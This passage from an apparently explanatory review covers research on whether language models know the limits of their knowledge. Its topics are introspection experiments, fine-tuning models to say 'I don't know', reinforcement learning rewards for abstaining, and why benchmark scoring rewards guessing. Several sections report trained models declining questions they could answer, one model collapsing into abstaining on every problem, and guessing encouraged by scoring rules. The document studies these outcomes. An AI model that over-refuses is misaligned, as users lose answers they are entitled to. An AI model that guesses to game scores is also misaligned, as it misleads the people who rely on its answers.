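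Their objection is strongest against the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways, and weaker against the experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour. The missing advantage over near-copies doesn't rule out self-simulation, because a model that predicts itself by working out what it would say will also be right about a copy that would say the same thing.

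A different result from Song and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's reports and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both measures usually identified the grammatical sentence. If the models were basing their reports on those probabilities, the correlation should have been much higher. But Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict their own behavior, and Binder and colleagues had found that models were poor at this before training. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. Neither group tested whether models know which factual questions they can answer.

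### Checking a state or relying on a separate circuit

Even a model with private knowledge of its abilities might not inspect its own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) distinguishes introspection from self-modelling, in which a model has learned facts about itself or can predict its behaviour. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But he does not think the experiments by Binder and colleagues show that models are aware of their current internal processing.

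Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report about its own state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must also influence the report internally, so a model that infers its state by reading its earlier output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just turn the state into words. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

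A model could judge whether it knows an answer by checking its memory or by using a separate estimate of what its memory contains. Suppose someone asks a model whether it knows where Michael Jordan was born. It could start to retrieve the birthplace and report whether anything came up. Or a separate circuit could respond to the familiar name and produce a "yes" without accessing the memory. Both methods give the same reply if the model has learned the birthplace. If it has learned Jordan's name and team but not his birthplace, the first method would find nothing, while the second could still produce a "yes".

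The best evidence for a separate circuit comes from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognising a known entity appeared to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. Fu and colleagues' experiment also fits this account, because most of their models' judgements about what they knew did not keep up with newly learned facts.

A separate circuit could still provide private knowledge. If training had adjusted it to what a particular model has learned, it might predict that model's success better than any outsider could. But it would be liable to go out of date, or to make mistakes about facts that don't follow the usual pattern.

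GPT-4o's predictions, however, followed its new behaviour without further training in prediction. The order of training may help explain the different result. Binder and colleagues taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour before they changed that behaviour, while Fu and colleagues taught their models new facts first and trained the judgement afterwards. Training the judgement before adding new facts would test more directly whether a model can learn to check its memory.

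Lindsey's experiments give the clearest evidence that some reports depend on internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's hidden states. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not just interpreting its own output.

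*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this can happen in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of features in later layers promotes the answer "no". Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress that default, so the model can report the disturbance. The base model lacked this circuit. Experiments on another model, OLMo, suggest that the ability comes from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, since supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce it.

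These experiments show that a model's report can depend on an internal state, but that state is an artificial disturbance rather than the presence or absence of a fact. For factual knowledge, the best causal evidence comes from steering the features for familiar names, which can make a model answer or decline. But steering them barely changed what Gemma 2 2B said when Ferrando and colleagues asked it directly whether it was sure it knew a name. Familiarity is also only partly private to the model, since a subject's popularity, which outsiders can measure, predicts many of the same errors.

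To show self-knowledge, the same signal must be both private to the model and used in its reports. Ashuach and colleagues found evidence of private information about factual success, but they describe their analysis as correlational. They suggest steering models along the direction that predicts success to see whether their answers become more or less accurate. To test self-knowledge, researchers would also need to check whether steering changes the model's reply when asked if it knows the answer.

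## Training models on labels made from their own answers

Developers can change how readily a model declines to answer without settling whether it inspects its own knowledge. They test which questions the model answers correctly, then train it to answer those and decline the rest. Most versions of the method have four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set, once or several times.
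2. Label each question as known, uncertain or unknown for this model.
3. Write a target response that depends on the label.
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

### One question from each class

Suppose a small model answers each of three questions eight times, and the eight-answer rule described earlier supplies the labels.

| Question | Sampled answers | Label | Training target |
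|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote "The Origin of Species"? | Charles Darwin (8) | Known | "Charles Darwin." |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (4), Sydney (3), Melbourne (1) | Uncertain | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." |
| Who was mayor of Ghent in 1931? | Eight different names, all wrong | Unknown | "I don't know." |

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each target. For a question $q$ and a target with tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_T$, it reduces the loss

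$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

which is near zero when the model already gives the target. The Darwin question therefore changes the model very little, and most of the change comes from the other two.

This training is meant to teach the model to connect some internal sign of ignorance with the words "I don't know", so that it also declines other questions it can't answer. But the loss doesn't specify which sign to use. A model could reduce the loss on the Ghent question just as much by learning to decline all questions about mayors. It could also learn to decline when its answers are inconsistent, as models trained to predict their own accuracy often did on unfamiliar subjects.

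For an uncertain question, the developer can write a target that expresses doubt, as in the table, use "I don't know" as the target, or drop the question from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sets that each contained a single SliCK category, with the correct answers as targets. The model answered 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly after training on HighlyKnown questions alone, and 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown questions alone. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was nearly the same in both cases (98.7% and 98.4%). Training on the correct answers to uncertain questions therefore helps a model recall what it half knows, and replacing those answers with "I don't know" loses this benefit.

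### R-Tuning, the Idk dataset and Llama 3

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this method, needed only one answer per question. It labelled a question certain if the model's answer matched the reference and uncertain if it didn't. Every training target contained the correct answer, followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

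The label for the Australian question in the example would depend on a single answer, and the model gets that question right half the time. The target for the Ghent question would be the mayor's real name followed by "I am unsure", so it would contain a fact the model doesn't know.

The researchers scored the trained models by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and averaged the share that were correct as the cut-off moved down the list. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. "New subjects" means the test questions came from subject areas not in the training data.

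| Test questions | LLaMA-7B, ordinary | LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning | LLaMA-13B, ordinary | LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 58.2 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 66.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

The larger model gained a lot in three of the four tests. The smaller one gained little, and on new ParaRel subjects it did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning also did better on a sixth dataset left out of training, and they describe refusal as a skill that carries over between tasks. However, average precision rises with accuracy as well as with how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, since a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy. The gains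 therefore don't by themselves show that self-knowledge improved.

Cheng and colleagues made a stricter dataset from TriviaQA, called Idk (for "I don't know"). They kept the answers only to questions that passed their ten-out-of-ten test and replaced the rest with a standard refusal, as they would have for the Australian question. They compared several ways of using the data, including instructions in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The trained assistant declined more of the questions it could not answer and was significantly more truthful than the original.

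*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure that Meta used in developing Llama 3. The developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. The model answered each question several times and then judged its answers against the passage, so nobody had to write reference answers. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target.

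This procedure targets questions on which the model would otherwise hallucinate. In the example, the Ghent question would get a refusal, but the Australian question would not, because the model sometimes answers it correctly. Because the procedure starts from pretraining text, the model has at least encountered each fact. Gekhman and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers kept the fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

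### Using confidence instead of an answer key

*Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoKE, a method that labels questions without using reference answers. CoKE takes the model's greedy answer and scores it by the probability of its least likely token. If "Charles" has probability 0.9 and "Darwin" 0.95, the answer scores 0.9. CoKE labels questions that score above an upper threshold as known and those that score below a lower threshold as unknown, and discards the rest. The model then learns to give its original answer to known questions and to admit that it doesn't know the answer to unknown ones.

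For each question, CoKE trains the model on three prompts, which are the question itself, a prompt about whether the model knows the answer, and a prompt about whether it is sure of a given answer. It adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the probabilities of equivalent responses to these prompts, to encourage consistent verdicts.

Labels made from a model's own answers, like other labels made without an answer key, wrongly mark confident errors as known. A model that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital therefore learns to keep giving that answer.

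Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TriviaQA questions and tested it on new TriviaQA questions and two other datasets, Natural Questions and PopQA. In the table, "kept" is the share of the original model's correct answers that are still correct after training. "Avoided" is the share of the original model's errors that the trained model replaces with an admission of ignorance or a correct answer. All figures are percentages.

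| Training | TriviaQA, kept | TriviaQA, avoided | Natural Questions, kept | Natural Questions, avoided | PopQA, kept | PopQA, avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 93.9 | 6.2 | 88.6 | 3.1 | 93.5 | 1.9 |
| Graded labels, unknown answers replaced | 80.8 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 87.6 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| CoKE | 76.1 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 84.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

Training on correct answers alone removed almost none of the errors. Replacing the answers to unknown questions removed most of them, but on Natural Questions the model also lost more than half of its correct answers. The original model answered about 17 of every 100 of those questions correctly and 83 incorrectly. After training on graded labels, it still answered about eight of the 17 correctly and gave wrong answers to about ten of the 83.

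The most common failure of this kind of training is that a model taught to decline what it doesn't know also declines much of what it does know, especially on questions unlike those in its training set. CoKE kept more correct answers than graded labels did on the two new datasets, Natural Questions and PopQA, but fewer on TriviaQA. Its advantage was less consistent with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When the researchers averaged the "kept" and "avoided" figures, graded labels scored higher on TriviaQA (82.0 against 73.3), the two methods were level on Natural Questions, and CoKE scored higher on PopQA (76.4 against 73.6).

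The same problem arises when the label depends on a document. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained models to judge whether a text contained enough information to answer a question. The models became better at spotting insufficient texts but worse at answering when the text did contain the answer. Training on ordinary question answering then weakened their ability to reject insufficient texts, so the researchers added a second training stage on following instructions.

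### Using the labels to decide when to search

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, used labels to decide when a model should look up an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question from Qwen2-7B and counted the question as known if about 90% or more were correct. They then trained a second copy of the model, the Knowledge Boundary Model, to predict this label from the question. At test time, the answering model received questions labelled known directly, and all others only after a Google search.

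A second version needed no reference answers. It measured certainty with the formula given earlier for consistency, except that $M$ was the number of different answers among the 30. If 29 answers agree and one differs, certainty is only 0.79, and more kinds of disagreement lower it further. With a threshold of 0.9, only a question with 30 identical answers can count as known.

The table gives averages over 11 English and Chinese datasets. The last column shows the accuracy when the same share of searches goes to questions chosen at random.

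| Method | Questions searched | Accuracy | Accuracy with random searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 53.4% | – |
| Always search | 100% | 79.2% | – |
| Ask Qwen2-7B whether to search | 65.9% | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| Labels from correct answers | 67.5% | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| Labels from certainty | 86.5% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

Training on labels from correct answers reduced searches by about a third and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy was about four points higher than with random searching, which is good evidence that the trained model could identify questions where a search would help. The certainty version searched much more often, as expected from its strict formula.

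Searching can also make answers less accurate. On a set of medical examination questions, the model scored 74.3% without searching and 68.4% when it searched every time. With labels from correct answers, the system searched for only 30.2% of those questions and scored 73.3%.

Errors in the labels usually matter less when the model uses them to decide whether to search, because an unnecessary search wastes a little time, whereas an unnecessary "I don't know" leaves the user without an answer. But the right label may change once the model has retrieved documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to models with retrieved documents, and trains a model to refuse only when it lacks the answer with those documents.

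### K2-Horizon labels the question instead of the model

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and some later developers label their data differently. For example, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence sorts questions by whether public information gives a reliable answer, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six open models with up to 375 billion parameters.

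The developers collected passages from public sources and had a language model write six questions with answers for each passage. They filtered out badly formed questions and answers that the passage didn't support. A language model then reviewed each question with its answer and source. It kept the answers to questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts. If an answer depended on a particular record or an unstated date, such as the calories in an unspecified version of a product, the model replaced it with the label "[IDK]".

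All three questions in the earlier example, including the one about Ghent, would keep their answers under this rule, because somebody could look up each answer whether or not the model knows it.

The next step depends on what the particular model knows. For each question, the developers generated four responses with a prompt that allowed the model to answer or abstain. They kept fully correct answers and abstentions, and discarded wrong or partly correct answers. A model that gives two wrong names for the mayor and abstains twice supplies two examples of abstaining, while one that gives four wrong names supplies none. This selection can teach a model to abstain more consistently on questions where it already sometimes abstains, but it provides no examples for questions that the model always answers confidently and wrongly. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 does use such questions.

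*Abstain-R1* also begins with data labelled by answerability, built from AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and target responses. When a question lacked information, the target response was an abstention followed by a request for the missing information. This is more useful than a bare refusal for a flawed question, but it can't help with the question about the mayor of Ghent, which isn't missing any information.

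### Why teaching a model new facts makes it hallucinate

The SliCK study by Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on the correct answers to unknown questions, an alternative to teaching it to refuse them, makes it less reliable on other questions. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tested it on questions about other facts. They compared stopping when the model did best on a separate development set, after five to ten passes through the data, with stopping after 50 passes, by which time it had learned every training example.

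The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the early stopping point, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set barely changed the test results. Test accuracy fell later, as the model learned the rest. When half the examples were Unknown, it fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the two stopping points. When all the examples were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model could no longer answer many questions it used to get right reliably.

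The researchers summarised the effect with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown ones the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4.2 points, which matches the observed drop. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set. Learning where one place is located, for instance, could lead to a wrong answer about who founded a company.

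One explanation is that each unknown example trains the model to give an answer that its stored knowledge doesn't support, and the model then does the same on other questions. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the main cause is forgetting, because new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

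The researchers taught the model invented places and their supposed countries to test whether the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge or from interference. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the habit were the only cause, both kinds should do equal harm. After a million facts with realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers it fell by no more than four.

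Partly random names had intermediate effects. The table shows the results after 10,000 new facts. It also shows the average similarity, before training, between the model's hidden states for the invented names and for real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
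| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating each stored fact as a pair of vectors, a key $k$ for the subject and an output direction $u$ for the answer. When the model learns a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$, the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject changes by approximately

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

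where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A random identifier has a less similar key, so it has little effect on Milan.

The experiment with invented names is strong evidence that interference matters, because habit alone wouldn't explain why the damage grows so much with realistic names. Habit could still contribute, since a model might also learn to treat strings that look like identifiers as a special case.

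Interference may also explain why "I don't know" is a safer target than the missing answer. The model has no new fact to store, so nothing overwrites the old ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both stopping points. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the questions. It got about 36% of all questions right and about 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for a model that answered everything.

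R-Tuning's standard targets lack this protection, because they include the correct answer even when the model doesn't know it. The researchers made only one pass through the data. That probably limited the damage, since PaLM 2 learned most of its Unknown examples later in training.

Developers who want to teach new facts can reduce the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained on new facts as well, with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. This self-distillation reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to two and taught nearly as many new facts. Developers who only want to teach a format or a way of responding can also reduce forgetting by training just the attention layers. The model then learned about 1% of the unknown facts and still answered 93% of the other known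 questions correctly. CoKE restricts training to the attention layers for the same reason.

### Labels that go out of date

A label describes the model that answered the questions, and fine-tuning produces a different model. After standard fine-tuning on known and unknown facts, Kaplan and colleagues' Qwen model correctly answered only 78% of the held-out questions that had been labelled HighlyKnown, so the label was out of date for the other 22%. Refusals based on the old labels would have missed these questions, because the model knew the answers when it was first tested.

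"Unknown" labels can become wrong when a model learns something new. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues described earlier, some models declined questions they had just learned to answer. So developers should make the labels from the latest version of a model, after any training that changes its knowledge, and check them again afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues' milder methods lessen the problem because they change fewer stored facts.

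### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels made in advance. The model answers questions during training, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score always concerns the current model. A simple reward has separate values for the three outcomes:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right} \\ c & \text{abstains} \\ 0 & \text{wrong} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

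A model that would be right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average by answering, so answering scores higher than abstaining if $p > c$. In the earlier example, the model is right about Australia half the time, so it should answer that question if $c$ is 0.4 and abstain if $c$ is 0.6. If abstaining scored zero, guessing would never score lower on average than abstaining.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard methods often fail to learn from this reward. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with $c = 0.4$, it came to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, a model that is rarely right earns more by abstaining, so it abstains more and more. Once it abstains almost every time, nearly all its responses earn the same reward, and it gets almost no signal to attempt easier problems again. In a maze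 task where the model could go to a safe square instead of the goal, the same thing happened with any $c$ of 0.3 or more. With $c = 0.1$, the model stopped using the safe square.

Their solution, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity. For each problem, let $p_S$ be the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error:

$$J = (1-c)\ln p_S + c \ln(1-p_E)$$

The logarithm makes an additional success worth more when successes are rare. Suppose $c = 0.4$ and successes replace abstentions, leaving the error rate unchanged. Increasing the success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.416 to $J$, while increasing it from 50% to 51% adds 0.012. The average reward would rise by 0.006 in both cases. The logarithm therefore strongly encourages a model that almost always abstains to attempt a problem it can sometimes solve.

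The new objective is also less strict about guessing. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ whenever it attempts a problem, and can choose only how often to try. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero shows that the best share of attempts is

$$a = \min\left(1, \frac{1-c}{1-p}\right)$$

When $p$ is at least $c$, the model should always answer under both $J$ and the original reward. When $p$ is lower, the model should always abstain under the original reward, but $J$ is highest when it answers some of the time. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, for example, it should answer 40% of the time. In practice, if none of the sampled attempts at a problem succeeds, the first term provides no signal and training pushes the model towards abstaining.

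The researchers trained each model with five values of $c$ at once and told it in the prompt how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced Qwen3-4B's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The less cautious version was right on at most 21% of the problems, so the cautious version was right on at most 18% and abstained on most of the rest. This is a large improvement for someone who must check every answer.

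The trained model often explained why it was abstaining, for instance because it couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake in its working. This limits how far the result applies to factual questions, because a model that names the wrong mayor has no working to check. When Arora and colleagues tested the model on AbstentionBench, its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$, compared with 0.590 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Training on mathematics therefore partly carried over to other subjects, but AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model can recognise questions nobody could answer as asked.

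### Training the answering model or a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning to a separate answer selector on factual questions. The reward was $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the previous reward with $c = \tau$ and $\tau$ subtracted from every outcome, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$.

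They trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of reinforcement learning and gave it the value of $\tau$ in the prompt. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged, sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and graded them. They then used these grades to train a second component to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above $\tau$. The selector is a trained form of P(True), with labels for individual answers instead of whole questions.

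The researchers tested each method with $\tau$ at 0.65 and 0.85, values that the reinforcement learning had not used. The table gives averages and, for reinforcement learning, shows the best of the four versions. A system that always abstains gets a reward of 0.

| Method | TriviaQA, reward | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, errors among answers | Natural Questions, reward | Natural Questions, answered | Natural Questions, errors among answers |
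|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told $\tau$ | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's P(True), calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but on TriviaQA it scored lower than simply calibrating the original model's P(True). The selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter with fewer errors, and it outperformed the filter in all three training runs. The differences between the versions of reinforcement learning varied from run to run, so the experiment can't show which is best.

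The reward signal may explain part of the difficulty. Training compares each response with the average of others to the same question. If none of the responses abstains, changing $\tau$ raises or lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels the change. The model can learn how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining only if it sometimes abstains. The researchers used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence against the approach in general.

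On Natural Questions, all the methods did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well there (AUROC 0.787, against 0.852 on TriviaQA), but the researchers had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, and these were too high for the new questions. At $\tau = 0.85$, the selector should release an answer only if it has more than an 85% chance of being right, but only about 66% of the answers it released were correct. Because the ranking transferred better than the calibration, recalibrating on a small set of graded answers from the new source might fix much of the problem.

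Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that exact matching had marked 40 correct ones wrong. After they corrected these grades, the selector's reward on Natural Questions was −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish it from always abstaining. Training with a grader that rejects correct answers can also teach a model to withhold answers it knows.

Training a separate selector or the Knowledge Boundary Model can't change what the answering model knows, so both avoid one cause of stale labels. But if developers later retrain or replace the answering model, they need to collect and grade new answers before relying on either one.

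## When models say they do not know

To decline a question it can't answer, a model needs information that its answer would probably be wrong, and that information has to affect its reply. A model can have the information and still answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. Answers that vary this much are a good sign that a model doesn't know, but DeepSeek-V3 never declined to answer.

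Kirichenko and colleagues found the same gap in reasoning models, and Llama-3.1-8B's admissions of ignorance differ between Arabic and English. Both findings suggest that whether a model declines to answer depends on more than what it knows. One influence is what its developers reward.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even when the data has no errors, and that later training doesn't remove them because most tests reward guessing.

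The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose a classifier receives an equal mix of true statements and random plausible errors, and has to sort them. Any language model can do this job by accepting a statement when its probability is above a cut-off. The researchers prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

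where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate as a classifier, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a narrow measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output and the training text contain statements above the cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small.

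A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small too. If the training data contain no clue to a person's birthday, the classifier can only guess. Its error rate is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays the model generates for such people will be false.

The researchers use the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But pretraining aims to model ordinary text, which such a program would do poorly.

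Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each response as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

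When a benchmark gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average than declining to answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If two models know the same things and one guesses whenever the other declines, the one that guesses will rank higher on nearly every leaderboard.

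### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions would give a threshold $t$, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average score for giving it is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives

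$$p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than $t$. This is the reward that Terven and colleagues used in training, divided by $1-t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and a model with a 60% chance of being right scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average by answering. If errors cost nothing, the same answer is worth +0.6.

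| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Hallucination researchers have too, but usually without stating them in the instructions to the model. Kalai and colleagues think the instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise a model that answers more often scores better under small penalties, and one that abstains more often scores better under large penalties. If the threshold is stated, a model can adjust to it, and a single model can be best at every setting. A tester can also raise the threshold and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

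They want these instructions added to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because they think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many leaderboards that reward guessing.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues show how a model should behave to get a high score, but they don't show that benchmarks caused any real model to hallucinate. Benchmarks rank finished models and don't adjust their parameters. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model's behaviour.

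In defence of Kalai and colleagues, developers often use the same right-or-wrong marking as a training reward. AbstentionBench found that the Tülu 3 models abstained less after training with this kind of reward. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence supports their account of training rewards more than their emphasis on leaderboards. Developers can change their own rewards even if public benchmarks keep the same scoring.

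Another objection is that a penalty can't supply information the model lacks. A model that is 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose three points. Penalties during training could lower its confidence on such questions, but only if these errors share a feature that the model can detect. Cheang and colleagues' attempt to train refusals on associated hallucinations suggests that this is hard. The incentive argument therefore applies best to the birthday question, where the model's answers already vary.

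Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and useful answer to the birthday question, but it earns no credit on a test that requires a date. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty for an error would depend on the harm it does, which varies with the user and the task. They defend stated thresholds as a practical compromise because the marking is objective even when the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

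"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

One prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models answer without search or other tools. In the prompt, they are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

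A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If $C$, $P$, $W$ and $A$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, wrong and unattempted questions, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C - W}{C + P + W + A}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{P + W + A}$$

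A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, so this is the threshold rule with $t = 0.5$, although the prompt doesn't include the threshold. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model doesn't get right. In 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or 49% of all questions. The rate also depends on the choice of hard questions, so it doesn't show how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

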